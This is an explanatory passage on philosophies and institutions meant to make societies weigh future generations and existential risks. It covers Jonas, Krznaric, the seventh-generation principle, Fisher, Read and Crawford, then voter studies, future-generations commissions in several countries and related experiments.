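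Jonas thought that nobody may stake the existence of humanity on anything. He would therefore refuse a new technology that had a 99 per cent chance of making the future twice as good and a 1 per cent chance of ending it. Someone who goes by expected value would accept it, because if the future is worth 1 without the technology, its expected value with the technology is 1.98.

His rule is much less useful when every option could end in catastrophe. A ban on advanced biology might prevent an engineered plague, but it might also leave the world without a vaccine against a natural one. Giving priority to the worst forecast doesn't help anyone choose between allowing the research and banning it, because both choices have a catastrophic forecast. The rule works best for risks that people take to gain an improvement they could do without.

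Jonas thought that people would follow such a rule only if they learned to fear for others. We fear our own deaths without effort, but we have to imagine the fate of distant descendants before it can frighten us. He called this practice a "heuristics of fear", because people who recoil from an imagined future discover what they want to protect.

Psychologists have tested the effects of frightening messages, though not of Jonas's kind of fear. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues reviewed 127 papers and found that such messages usually changed attitudes and behaviour, by about 0.3 standard deviations on average. The messages worked better when they also told people what they could do. But most of them concerned dangers to the people receiving them, such as disease.

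In a larger experiment closer to Jonas's subject, published in 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues compared 11 ways to promote action on climate change, with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. Messages meant to arouse negative emotions made people about 12 per cent more willing to share information about climate change. But they also reduced the work people did to have trees planted by searching pages of numbers, a task much like the one in the charity experiment with MacAskill's lecture. Fear seems to be better at getting people to spread a warning than at getting them to work.

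Jonas defended people who warn of disaster. The Claremont Review of Books' *Technology, Philosophy and Faith* quotes his remark that the "prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming", so it would be unjust to mock the alarmists if things turn out well. His argument is fair when somebody acted on the warning, as governments did to protect the ozone layer. If nobody acted and nothing happened, the forecast was probably too gloomy, and a forecaster who never admits this will be hard to trust.

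Critics have also accused Jonas of favouring tyranny. He speculated that only a well-meaning dictatorship, perhaps supported by a "noble lie" to the public, might be able to impose the sacrifices that an ecological crisis would require. Dinneen reads these passages as warnings, meant to frighten people into changing freely before someone forces them to. That reading makes Jonas more consistent, since people who are coerced and deceived are hardly taking responsibility, but a reader could easily take the passages as advice.

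### How to be a good ancestor

In *The Good Ancestor* (2020), the philosopher Roman Krznaric focuses more on changing habits of mind than on proving a duty to future generations. His summary of the book for the Long Now Foundation, *Six Ways to Think Long Term*, sets a hundred years as the minimum for long-term thinking because that span takes people beyond their own lifetimes.

Krznaric blames short-term thinking on six influences. Mechanical clocks made people hurry, and phones now distract them. Elections and financial speculation reward quick results. Global networks make even the near future hard to predict, and the pursuit of endless economic growth pushes the planet past its ecological limits.

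This list explains impatience in general better than it explains the neglect of existential risks. Governments neglected the danger of nuclear war long before smartphones existed. The Soviet government was no more careful, although it had neither competitive elections nor a stock market.

His first remedy is to recognize how briefly humans have existed compared with the Earth. He also wants people to think about how strangers in later centuries will remember them, treat those strangers justly, and plan projects that will outlast their planners, as the builders of medieval cathedrals did. He recommends exploring several possible futures, including collapse. Finally, he thinks societies need a shared goal, which should be to live within the limits of the one planet known to support life. He cites an estimate that humanity uses resources as if it had 1.6 Earths.

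Krznaric recognises that long-term thinking can serve bad ends. Hitler wanted a Reich that would last a thousand years, and a former head of Goldman Sachs boasted that his bank was "long-term greedy". Krznaric therefore combines long-term projects with justice towards future generations.

Some of his examples also suggest that people can build for the long term without thinking about it much. London's Victorian sewers still work, but Parliament paid for them because the smell of the Thames became unbearable inside the Houses of Parliament during the "Great Stink" of 1858. A threat of extinction may cause no such immediate nuisance until it is too late.

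### Do people act for the sake of their legacy?

Psychologists have tested the part of Krznaric's programme that concerns being remembered. In 2015 Lisa Zaval, Ezra Markowitz and Elke Weber published an experiment with about 300 Americans. Those who wrote a short essay about what they wanted future generations to remember them for then expressed stronger belief in climate change and stronger intentions to protect the environment than the control group. They also promised more of a possible $10 bonus to a tree-planting charity.

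The experiment is encouraging because the essay contained no argument about climate change or the number of future people. The participants already wanted to leave a good legacy and only needed a reminder. But the sums were small, and the researchers measured everything in the same session. The experiment also can't show whether people were thinking of strangers in later centuries, as Krznaric recommends, or of their own grandchildren.

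The 2024 climate experiment included a similar exercise, in which people wrote a letter to a child they knew, for the child to read as an adult. The letter raised support for climate policies by only 2.6 per cent, though this was the largest increase from any of the 11 methods. None of the methods made people do more of the tedious work for trees.

Neither experiment concerned extinction. The wish for a legacy could either strengthen or weaken efforts to prevent it. People who want to be remembered have a strong reason to ensure that someone survives to remember them. However, preventing a disaster earns little credit, so a leader who thinks about legacy may choose a monument over a safety programme.

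### The seventh generation

Krznaric illustrates justice between generations with the principle of considering how a decision will affect people seven generations from now. He credits it to some Native American peoples, including the Oglala Lakota of South Dakota. Most writers instead trace it to the Great Law of Peace, the founding law of the Haudenosaunee (or Iroquois), a confederacy of nations with homelands in and around what is now New York State.

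The Great Law is an oral tradition with several written versions. In the version that the archaeologist Arthur Parker published in 1916, leaders must keep in view the coming generations, including "the unborn of the future Nation". The passage does not limit this duty to seven generations. Oren Lyons, a faithkeeper of the Onondaga, one of the Haudenosaunee nations, stated the principle in its now familiar form in 1980, when he described concern for the seventh generation to come as one of the first duties of a chief.

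According to the political scientist David Wilkins, the Standing Rock Sioux scholar Vine Deloria Jr. counted the seven generations differently, as those a person might know, from great-grandparents to great-grandchildren. If a generation lasts 25 years, Lyons's version reaches about 175 years ahead and Deloria's about 75. Deloria's version also includes duties to ancestors, which the popular one leaves out.

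Campaigners for the legal rights of young people now cite the principle, and an American cleaning products company is named after it. Such uses can turn a rule for the leaders of particular nations, which have their own ceremonies and laws, into a general slogan about sustainability.

The principle has a shorter horizon than longtermism, and shorter even than the 17 generations that the average American surveyed by Law and colleagues wanted society to consider. But 175 years would cover most of the existential risks that governments can do anything about today, and a council can ask itself the question before every decision.

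Researchers do not seem to have tested whether groups that follow the principle make safer decisions. Supporters can point to good long-term management by Native American nations. The Menominee of Wisconsin, for instance, have cut timber from their forest since the 1850s, and it holds more wood today than it did then. But the Menominee keep most of the benefit of the trees they spare, unlike a nation that pays to prevent extinction.

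### Flames, shrines and chalk horses

The BBC journalist Richard Fisher began to think about the far future when he realised that his newborn daughter might live to see 2100. In *The Long View* (2023) he blames short-termism on "temporal stresses", meaning pressures that keep attention on the present. The Listener's review mentions election cycles, quarterly profit targets and a constant flow of information.

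An essay shared by MAHB, an environmental network at Stanford University, quotes the sociologist Elise Boulding, who wrote in 1978 that modern society suffered from "temporal exhaustion". She thought that people who are out of breath from dealing with the present have no energy left to imagine the future.

Fisher accepts that longtermist calculations are one way to take a long view, but he prefers to start from relationships. He describes practices that connect people to past and future generations. Zoroastrians keep sacred fires burning, and Shinto worshippers in Japan have been rebuilding their grand shrine at Ise for more than 1,300 years. In England, volunteers renew the chalk of the prehistoric White Horse of Uffington. In Utrecht, a poem set in the paving grows by one letter every Saturday. Fisher says that when people see themselves as part of a chain of generations, they stop seeing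 future generations as strangers.

This approach fits what psychologists know about scope neglect. A person who feels nothing about a trillion lives may care a good deal about the stranger who will one day look after the same shrine. But the famous rituals are the ones that survived, and nobody knows how many others died out. Even at Ise, civil wars interrupted the rebuilding for more than a century. There also seems to be no study of whether caring for a shrine makes people more willing to pay for protection against pandemics.

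Fisher also thinks people need better words for the long term. The Good Men Project lists some of his own, such as "time-blinkered" for people who have fallen into short-termism without noticing. The Psychologist adds "temporal windows" for places where deep time is visible, such as Siccar Point in Scotland, where rocks that formed 60 million years apart lie side by side.

The best-known evidence that language affects patience comes from research on grammar. In 2013 the economist Keith Chen reported that people save more if their language lets them use the present tense to talk about the future, as German does ("it rains tomorrow"). But people who speak related languages often share customs as well as grammar. When Chen and two linguists accounted for this in 2015, the link weakened, and under one method it disappeared. Neither study tested whether learning a new word changes people's choices.

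### Rupert Read's case for less powerful technology

Krznaric puts care for the Earth before settlements on other planets. The British philosopher Rupert Read goes further in *Climate crisis and the dangers of tech-obsessed 'long-termism'*, treating the ambition to expand as part of the danger. He wants people to care about the world a thousand years from now, when most of its ice will have melted if emissions stay on their present course. He recommends that humanity consider deliberately reducing its technological power. He also argues that communities should become more local and that citizens should decide democratically which technologies to develop.

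Read argues that longtermists have taken over the name "long-term thinking" and applied it to a future of space settlement, economic growth and ever more advanced machines. In *Earth vs. Futurism* (Resilience, 2022), he rejects the idea that it would be an "astronomical waste" if humanity stayed on Earth and trillions of possible people never existed. He argues that we would wrong our descendants by destroying the conditions they need to live, but that we wrong nobody by declining to create extra people. He sees good ancestors as guardians of the future, with no duty to fill the galaxy.

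He also argues that growth and a larger population would speed up climate change, which he calls a "white swan", meaning a disaster everyone can see coming. He accuses longtermists of neglecting climate change in favour of speculative threats such as a robot takeover.

Part of this dispute is about values, and people can agree with Read about those without rejecting every measure against extinction. The rest is about whether warming could end humanity, and calling climate change foreseeable doesn't settle that. Read also exaggerates when he says longtermists find the death of 99 per cent of people acceptable. They think extinction would be far worse, but they can also think that losing 99 per cent of people would be the greatest disaster in history.

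Giving up dangerous technology would remove some risks, including engineered pandemics. But a world of small local economies might be unable to deflect an asteroid, and a country that gave up powerful technology on its own would be exposed to rivals that kept it. Tokugawa Japan let its gunmaking decline during two centuries of peace, though it never gave up guns altogether, and it had to rearm in a hurry after American warships arrived in 1853. No modern society has reduced its technological power as broadly as Read suggests, so there is little direct evidence of what would happen if one did.

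### A small planet among the stars

In 1990 the Voyager 1 spacecraft photographed the Earth from about six billion kilometres away, as a speck smaller than one pixel. The astronomer Carl Sagan, who had asked for the picture, named his 1994 book *Pale Blue Dot* after it. He thought seeing everyone's home as a tiny point should make people kinder to each other and more careful with the planet.

*Widening Perspectives* (Crawford, 2019) builds a political argument on this cosmic perspective. Crawford, a planetary scientist, argues that dangers such as climate change and nuclear weapons need joint action, which nationalism obstructs. People of all countries therefore need a shared identity, based on facts that everyone can accept. He thinks this identity can come from "big history", which tells the history of the universe, the Earth, life and humanity as a single story.

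He notes that nineteenth-century historians wrote national histories largely to help build nation states, and suggests that a common history might likewise help to build a common humanity. H. G. Wells wrote *The Outline of History* with this hope after the First World War, and called history "a race between education and catastrophe".

Pictures of Earth from space would add emotional force. Crawford quotes the astronaut Russell Schweickart, who recalled crossing borders again and again without seeing them. In *Widening Perspectives*, an earlier paper with the same main title, Crawford (2017) also gives a reason for caution that does not depend on national feeling. Earth is the only place where we know life exists, so the whole future of life in the universe may depend on keeping Earth habitable.

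The historian Fred Spier has objected that nobody can draw ethical conclusions from a factual history of the universe. Crawford agrees that such conclusions do not follow logically, but expects the story to influence people anyway. In 2019 he knew of no study that had tested this psychological claim. He suggested comparing people's outlooks before and after a course in big history, in several cultures. Such a study would also need a comparison group taking a different course, since any well-taught course might broaden students' outlooks.

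### Does the view from space change people?

In 1987 the writer Frank White coined the term "overview effect" for the change in outlook that many astronauts report. In 2006 Eva Ihle and colleagues published a survey of 39 astronauts and cosmonauts, who reported that space had changed how they saw the Earth more than it had changed any other part of their lives, such as their relationships or religious beliefs. But they were describing these changes from memory, and the survey had no comparison group. Greater appreciation of the Earth's beauty is also very different from support for shared institutions. Other researchers have tried to reproduce the effect with virtual reality headsets, but they have mostly measured awe and similar feelings soon afterwards.

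Crawford thinks photographs of Earth encouraged the environmental movement. He cites a sharp rise in American environmental laws in the late 1960s, but grants that the link may be impossible to prove. Apollo 8's "Earthrise" picture dates from December 1968, when concern was already growing. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* had come out in 1962, and Congress had passed the first Clean Air Act in 1963. The picture had no obvious effect on national rivalry either, since the world's nuclear arsenal kept growing until the mid-1980s.

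Better evidence links a sense of common humanity to cooperation. In 2012 Sam McFarland and colleagues published a questionnaire that measures how closely people identify with all humanity, compared with their community and country. High scorers knew more about humanitarian problems and were more willing to give to international relief.

In a study published in 2011, Nancy Buchan and colleagues tested cooperation with real money in six countries, including Iran, Russia and the United States. Each participant divided tokens between a private account, a local account and a world account. A token in the private account was worth 1 to its owner. A token in the local account paid 0.5 to each of four people, and one in the world account paid 0.25 to each of twelve. The world account produced the most in total, 3 per token, but the least for the giver. Countries face the same problem with global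 public goods.

People who identified more strongly with the world as a whole put more into the world account. This was true even after the researchers accounted for how much each person expected others to give, so optimism about other people does not fully explain the link. But the researchers only measured identity, without trying to change it, and generous people may simply be more likely to say they feel close to everyone. The results make Crawford's hope more plausible, but they don't show that lessons or photographs can create the identity he wants.

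### Could a world government become a permanent tyranny?

Crawford hopes that a common identity would eventually support a federal world government. It would handle only the problems that smaller governments can't, such as climate change and weapons of mass destruction. He draws on Hans Morgenthau, a leading theorist of power politics, who thought in 1948 that humanity needed a world state to survive. Morgenthau also thought that humanity lacked the sense of community needed to make such a state possible, or to keep it from being a threat.

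The threat would be especially serious for anyone concerned with existential risk, because a permanent world dictatorship would itself be an existential catastrophe. Kant feared that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism", though he expected it to collapse into anarchy. The economist Bryan Caplan was less confident that it would. In a 2008 chapter, he argued that totalitarian states have been unstable partly because their people and leaders could see freer and richer countries abroad. A world government would have no such neighbours, and new technology could make dissent easier to detect.

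Crawford's federation is meant to avoid this by leaving most powers with its members, but he does not explain in detail how it would stay limited. Member states that kept strong armed forces could resist a tyrant, but they could also fight each other. If they gave up those forces, the federation could prevent wars more easily, but nobody could stop it from breaking its own constitution.

The benefit of a world government would therefore have to be large. Suppose it cut the chance of extinction this century from 10 to 5 per cent, but had a 6 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. On these invented figures, the total risk would rise slightly. Treaties on single dangers carry much less risk of tyranny, and the Montreal Protocol succeeded without a world state or much sense of common identity.

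### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | What it aims to change | Method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas | Ethics that covers only the near term | A duty to preserve humanity, with extra weight for bad forecasts | Fear changes attitudes, but it reduced effort in the 63-country study |
| Krznaric | Habits that keep attention on the present | Legacy, long projects, living within the planet's limits | Thinking about legacy raised donations; a letter to a child slightly raised support for climate policy |
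| Seventh generation | Decisions that ignore descendants | A duty on leaders to consider them | Cases of good stewardship; no controlled test known |
| Fisher | "Temporal stresses" and distance from future people | Rituals, family ties, new vocabulary | Some rituals have lasted for centuries; no test of their effect on risk known |
| Read | Faith in growth and advanced technology | Less powerful technology under local democratic control | No modern trial on a large scale |
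| Sagan and Crawford | Narrow national identity | Big history and space exploration | Astronauts report change; global identity goes with cooperation; Crawford knew of no test of big history teaching |

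## Can institutions make governments look further ahead?

Most of these proposals depend on people thinking or feeling differently about the future. Political reformers hope to change what governments do even if nobody's outlook changes, by giving officials new duties, better information or an official critic. In the earlier inequality, they mainly want to raise *s*, the share of a programme's benefit that an official's position rewards.

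Elections can keep that share small. Suppose a government prepares for a kind of pandemic that has a 1 per cent chance of striking each year. There is a 96 per cent chance that it won't strike during a four-year term, and ministers will then have no visible results from the spending. If it does strike and the preparations work, voters will see a mild outbreak and may conclude that the government overspent.

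Many of the people who would benefit if governments looked further ahead cannot vote. Solovjew-Wartiovaara (2026), in *Lapset ja nuoret perivät päätösten seuraukset* ("Children and young people inherit the consequences of decisions"), presents a memo by Sitra, a Finnish public fund that studies the future. Finland's next government will make major decisions about the economy, AI, security and climate that children and future generations will live with but have no say in.

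Elections are an even weaker safeguard against extinction. Voters can punish a government for handling a flood badly, but nobody would be left to punish one that let humanity die out.

### What voters reward

The best-known evidence comes from natural disasters in the United States. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with votes in more than 3,000 counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated spending on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood defences.

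Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the party's vote share there rose by about 0.8 percentage points. They estimate that each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief spending.

Yet each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7.37 of damage over the next four-year election cycle. A 1 per cent increase in spending cost about $6.7 million and reduced damage by about 0.105 per cent, or $49 million. Since a flood wall keeps working after that, Healy and Malhotra also counted later benefits and estimated a total of about $15 per dollar spent, assuming 4 per cent interest and 6 per cent wear a year.

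The margin of error around the four-year figure runs from roughly $1.60 to $13, but even the low end is more than the cost. The figure is also an average, and the next dollar will achieve less if governments fund the most urgent projects first.

On these estimates, a president who spent $270 million on disaster relief could win about 10,000 votes. Spending the same amount on preparedness could prevent about $2 billion of damage but would win no votes. The federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

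In the paper's tests, voters' response to spending depended on who got the money. They rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, but not relief that paid for shared needs such as clearing debris. Despite the paper's title, the tests do not suggest that voters were short-sighted. Voters ignored preparedness projects even when the government started and finished them within one presidential term, and spending in the year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years.

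This weakens the case for longer terms in office. If voters mainly reward money paid directly to them, a president with eight years before the next election would still win few votes by building a flood wall, and even fewer by funding a programme that protects the whole world. But too little preparedness money went directly to individuals to show whether voters would reward measures such as grants for storm-proofing their own houses.

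French voters seem to behave similarly. Morvan and Paty (2024), in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, studied mayors who sought re-election between 2008 and 2020. A natural disaster reduced a mayor's chances of winning. Prevention plans limited the harm to the town's budget, but voters did not reward mayors for having one.

### Do voters dislike prevention or fail to notice it?

In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue that voters want prevention, even though a politician who wins no votes for it might conclude otherwise. In two large national surveys, they found that most Americans supported more spending on prevention even if it meant higher taxes or cuts elsewhere. Most also preferred prevention to relief, and respondents rewarded hypothetical candidates more for it. Many mentioned prevention before the researchers brought it up.

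People can be more willing to support a hypothetical tax than a real one, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Local and state ballot measures on disaster prevention passed about as often as other measures. In the one case where the researchers could find an earlier poll, support in the poll closely matched the result.

These findings are compatible with Healy and Malhotra's. Voters can decide directly on a flood wall when it is on the ballot, but they may never have heard of it when they vote for president. Information also mattered in a study by Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino, described in WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021). It found that opposition to preparedness spending came from ignorance or misconceptions about its advantages, not from a lack of personal experience of disasters.

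Politicians may be misinformed too. In *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor found that the public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, but state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief. A legislator who believes this has little reason to advertise a prevention programme, and voters who don't hear about the programme can't reward it.

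Better information might not be enough if voters distrust the people spending the money. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) built a model in which voters are fully rational and know that the government spends too little on prevention. They re-elect it anyway, and would punish it for spending more, because they don't know politicians' motives. A large flood programme could come from a conscientious leader or from one who wants to enrich a friendly contractor. If the corrupt motive is likely enough, a voter can reasonably treat the extra spending as a bad sign.

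Distrust also came up when Sitra interviewed Finnish decision-makers for a study due in 2027. *Vaikeiden valintojen vaalikausi häämöttää* ("An electoral term of hard choices looms"; Solovjew-Wartiovaara, 2026) reports the first findings. The interviewees named three main obstacles to long-term decisions: short-termism built into the political system, a lack of trust between decision-makers and between parties, and a lack of information about future effects. Trust matters because a 20-year programme needs the support of parties that will win later elections, and a party that expects its rivals to cancel the programme gains nothing by paying for its first four years.

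Politicians have some reason to blame the system rather than themselves, so their answers are not proof of what holds them back. But Finland has had a parliamentary committee for the future for more than 30 years, and Finnish decision-makers still name short-termism as one of their biggest problems.

### How a body for the future might work

The *Longtermist institutional reform report* from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, sorts the causes of political short-termism into three groups. Officials may lack knowledge, they may lack the motivation to help future people, or their institutions may stop them from acting even when they have both. These causes correspond roughly to *p*, *V* and *s*, so a reform that addresses one may not change the others.

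The mildest reforms give governments more knowledge. *The Long View* (Cargill and John, 2021) summarises four proposals by MacAskill and the philosopher Tyler John, beginning with research institutes and archivists inside government. Such an institute could publish forecasts and later check them, which would also help new ministers learn from their predecessors' mistakes.

John and MacAskill's second proposal is the posterity impact assessment, which would require lawmakers to describe a bill's long-term effects before voting on it. Many countries already require similar assessments of a project's environmental effects. The assessment works by making it embarrassing to ignore a danger, not by forbidding anything, so it is effective only if journalists, judges or opponents read it. Officials can also write an assessment to justify a decision they have already made.

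A commissioner or ombudsman for future generations has the job of reading it. A commissioner usually advises and criticises, while an ombudsman can also investigate complaints. Either can reward or shame politicians now, rather than leaving them to be judged in 30 years. A parliamentary committee does similar work. Its members are elected politicians from several parties, which could build some of the trust that the Finnish interviewees found lacking, but they face the same elections as their colleagues.

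The other two proposals avoid elections. A futures assembly would consist of ordinary citizens, chosen by lot, who would hear evidence and make recommendations on behalf of future people. They would not have to worry about re-election or donors. The most ambitious proposal is a house of the legislature for future generations, with a formal role in passing laws.

Members of such a chamber would need some reason to serve future generations, who can't yet hold them to account. One idea is to pay part of their pensions decades later, according to how a later chamber judges their work. This might encourage good long-term policy on roads and forests. It would do less to prevent extinction, because members who took that risk would lose their pensions only if everyone died, and the loss would then make no difference to them.

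### What existing bodies have done

No country has set up a full legislative chamber for future people, but several have tried weaker designs.

| Body | Period | Main formal power |
|---|---|---|
| Finland's Committee for the Future | Since 1993 | The government must send Parliament a report on the future each term, and the committee replies |
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations | 2001–2006 | It could demand information, and time to give an opinion on a bill |
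| Hungary's Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations | 2008–2011 | It could investigate complaints and challenge official decisions that harmed the environment |
| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner | Since 2016 | Public bodies must take reasonable steps to follow its recommendations, or give a good reason for not doing so |

Israel's commission had few staff, but its right to study a bill gave it influence, because waiting for its opinion could delay a law. Members of parliament came to resent this. They did not appoint a new commissioner when the first one's term ended in 2006, and they abolished the post in 2010. The commission's remit included health, education and the environment but not defence or foreign policy, so it could not have dealt with nuclear weapons.

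Hungary's commissioner, the environmental lawyer Sándor Fülöp, had stronger powers and used them. His office handled hundreds of complaints, mostly about local environmental problems. It also opposed a plan to build a NATO radar station on a hill near the city of Pécs. The government later dropped the plan, although residents had also challenged it in court and protested against it.

Hungary's new constitution, which took effect in 2012, merged the country's separate ombudsmen into a single office. The commissioner for future generations became a deputy who can no longer take cases to the Constitutional Court independently. The other specialised ombudsmen lost their offices too, so this was not simply revenge for the commissioner's decisions. Although the same constitution says that the nation must preserve its natural resources for future generations, the government weakened the official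 who could enforce that duty.

Finland's committee has lasted much longer, perhaps because nobody finds it threatening. It holds hearings, studies new technology and replies to the government's reports, but it does not normally write or amend laws. Its supporters say a generation of politicians has learned from it to think about the long term, and several prime ministers have sat on it. But it is very hard to name a law that Finland would not have passed without the committee.

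When COVID-19 arrived, Finland was one of the few European countries with a large emergency stock of masks. But Finland stockpiled because of its wars with the Soviet Union and its dependence on imports by sea, not because of the committee.

Wales went furthest in writing a duty to the future into law. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 set seven goals, including a resilient natural environment and a healthier population, and required 44 public bodies to work towards them. In 2019 the Welsh first minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected a motorway around Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion. A planning inspector had recommended building it, but the future generations commissioner, Sophie Howe, had opposed it. Drakeford cited the cost and the damage to protected wetlands, so the Act may have influenced the decision but was not the only reason for it.

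The Act is hard to enforce. When campaigners tried to use it to stop a council from closing a school, a judge refused to hear the case because its duties were too general and aspirational. The Act also has little to do with existential risks, because the British government controls defence, including nuclear weapons, and the Act's goals do not mention catastrophe.

The pandemic is a fairer test, because health is a Welsh responsibility. In July 2024 the COVID-19 inquiry concluded that the United Kingdom's four governments, which had planned mainly for influenza, had failed their citizens by preparing badly. The Act had been in force for less than four years when the disease appeared, so it had little time to change anything. Still, the duty to think about future generations clearly had not led officials to question the plan.

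### What followed the United Nations declaration?

In September 2024 the member states of the United Nations adopted a Declaration on Future Generations. They promised to consider the interests of people not yet born, make better use of long-range forecasting and strengthen cooperation between governments. They attached the declaration to a longer agreement, the Pact for the Future, in which they warned of catastrophic and existential risks. Neither text is legally binding.

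The declaration's main provision for checking progress is a General Assembly meeting in the 2028–29 session. It did not create a court, a fund or an inspector. António Guterres, then the Secretary-General, had also proposed a special envoy for future generations, but an envoy could only persuade governments.

Some reforms that followed the declaration may have had other causes. A European Union commissioner with responsibility for "intergenerational fairness" took office in December 2024, for instance, but the European Commission's president had announced the post five days before the United Nations adopted the declaration. The post and the declaration probably both grew out of the same campaign and the same public concern about the climate.

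Two years later, Solovjew-Wartiovaara still presented fairness between generations as something Finland needed to strengthen in its own decision-making, even though few countries have done more to encourage long-term thinking. The declaration may help campaigners hold governments to a public promise, but there is little sign so far that it has led any government to reduce an existential risk.

### Two experiments with future generations

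Only a handful of national bodies represent the future, and their powers differ, so we can't reliably tell from them whether such representation works. Two laboratory experiments isolated the effects of particular rules by keeping almost everything else the same.

Oliver Hauser and colleagues published the first in 2014, in *Cooperating with the Future*. Groups of five people shared a pool of 100 units, which were worth real money. Each person could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next group of five. If it took more, every later group got nothing. After each group, there was an 80 per cent chance that another would follow.

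A group could therefore share an extra 50 units by being greedy. But with an 80 per cent chance of continuing, an average of four more groups could have followed, each with 50 units to share, so the greedy choice deprived later groups of an expected 200 units.

When people chose individually, they almost always destroyed the pool within a few generations, even though roughly two-thirds of them took a sustainable 10 units or fewer. If four people take 10 and one takes 20, the total is 60 and the pool is gone. If each person independently has a two-thirds chance of taking 10 or fewer, all five will do so only about 13 per cent of the time.

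In other groups, members voted by each proposing an amount, and everyone received the median proposal, which is the third highest of the five. A group then needed only three restrained members to preserve the pool, and with the same mixture of people, about 79 per cent of groups would have them. The real groups did better than that and consistently preserved the pool. Voting also reassured people who were willing to hold back as long as others did.

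Voting failed when it bound only some members of the group, because the others could still take as much as they liked. The experiment therefore suggests that voting can help more with problems within a country than with dangers that cross borders. A country's vote for restraint doesn't bind its rivals, which is why arms control needs treaties.

Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues, in *Negotiating with the Future* (2017), tested a representative of future generations instead of a voting rule. Groups of three Japanese students negotiated over which of two sums to take, starting with 3,600 or 2,700 yen for the first group. Whenever a group took the larger sum, both options shrank by 900 yen for the next group. If four groups in a row did so, the larger option would fall to zero for the fifth.

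In some groups, the researchers asked one of the three members to negotiate on behalf of later groups. Of these groups, 60 per cent chose the smaller, sustainable sum, compared with 28 per cent of groups without a representative. The role had this effect even though the representative had no veto and earned nothing extra if later groups did well.

The Japanese town of Yahaba tried a similar idea outside the laboratory in 2015. Some residents discussed the town's future as themselves, while others imagined living there in 2060. The second group was more willing to recommend difficult projects with slow benefits. The town did not have to follow their advice, so the exercise still tested only what people say in a meeting.

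Both laboratory games made it unusually easy to do the right thing. Players knew exactly how much restraint was needed, the next group was real or highly likely, and the sacrifice was certain to help it, so there was no doubt about *p*. A minister deciding whether to fund research on engineered viruses has no such certainty, and may be meeting with people who represent powerful industries or worried generals.

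### Who can speak for people who don't exist?

Critics say the weaker of these bodies can only advise, so governments ignore them. They also object that the stronger ones can stop elected politicians from doing what their voters want, although no future person chose these bodies. Finland's committee is open to the first complaint, and Israeli politicians made the second about their commission.

It is also unclear how much power future people should have. If seats in parliament were divided by population, and 100 trillion people are still to be born, everyone alive today would together hold about one seat in 12,500. No reformer suggests anything like this. But any smaller share for future people would have to be a political compromise, because no principle of equal representation supports it.

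Defenders reply that democracies already give power to unelected people. Central banks set interest rates and constitutional courts strike down laws, partly because politicians looking for votes might misuse those powers. But the comparison is limited, because a central bank usually has a definite target, such as 2 per cent inflation, and the public can see within a few years whether the bank has met it. The public would have no such measure of whether an institution had served the interests of future generations.

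The power to delay bills could be a reasonable compromise. Britain's unelected House of Lords can hold up most bills for about a year, but the elected House of Commons can pass them in the end. A chamber for the future with the same power could force the government to defend a dangerous decision in public, but could not overrule it. The Israeli commission shows that politicians may not tolerate even this, though the commission was newer than the House of Lords and had less political support.

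Another objection is that nobody knows what future people will want. One advocate might oppose nuclear power because our descendants will inherit its waste, while another might support it because they will inherit a cooler climate. Both could claim to represent future people, who can't contradict them. Interest groups would therefore have a strong reason to try to get their own supporters appointed.

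The objection carries less weight for policies on existential risks than for most others. We can't know whether people in 2200 will prefer large cities or small towns, but they will almost certainly not want to die in an engineered plague or live under a dictatorship they can't overthrow. A body that dealt only with such dangers would have to guess less about what future people will want. It would still face hard choices, such as how much economic growth to give up for a small gain in safety.

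### Looking far ahead and missing the danger

A government can plan 50 years ahead and still neglect catastrophe, because it might plan only for sensible things like pensions, railways and forests. Founders Pledge describes short-termism and the poor management of existential risks as related but separate problems. It also admits that it does not know how much each cause contributes to short-termism or how far reform would change policy. It counts new future-focused bodies in Finland, Singapore and the United Kingdom among its recent successes. These examples show that governments will create such bodies, but not that the bodies make anyone safer.

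Some lawmakers have therefore started with specific risks. In 2022 the United States Congress required the government to assess global catastrophic risks over the next 30 years. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, published an assessment in 2024 that covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and volcanic eruptions. The law makes officials examine particular risks, which the Welsh Act never did, but it does not appoint anyone to represent future generations, and an assessment alone does not reduce any of the risks.

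Britain has tried both approaches. Cargill and John say that a parliamentary group for future generations, which had the equivalent of one full-time employee for a year, supported a bill modelled on the Welsh Act and pushed Parliament to set up a committee on risk. Both editors worked for an organisation that funds this kind of work, so they are not neutral judges. The bill never became law, but the House of Lords committee reported in December 2021 and criticised how the government prepared for extreme events.

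One of its targets was the official list of national risks, which estimated the chance of each disaster over only two years. The government later extended this to five years for accidents and natural hazards. For a disaster with a 0.2 per cent chance each year, the change raises the stated probability from about 0.4 per cent to 1 per cent. Such a disaster still ranks near the bottom for likelihood, so officials will prepare for it only if they give enough weight to how many people it could kill.

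## Does the case for action depend on caring about the far future?

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis already accounts for the number of people a disaster could kill. In the earlier calculation, removing a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction was worth about $3.4 trillion to Americans alone, because it would save an expected 340,000 American lives. That calculation excluded everyone who lives abroad or is not yet born.

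In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use calculations like this one to argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter at all. If they are right, lack of concern for the unborn cannot be the main cause of the neglect.

### What the ordinary rules recommend

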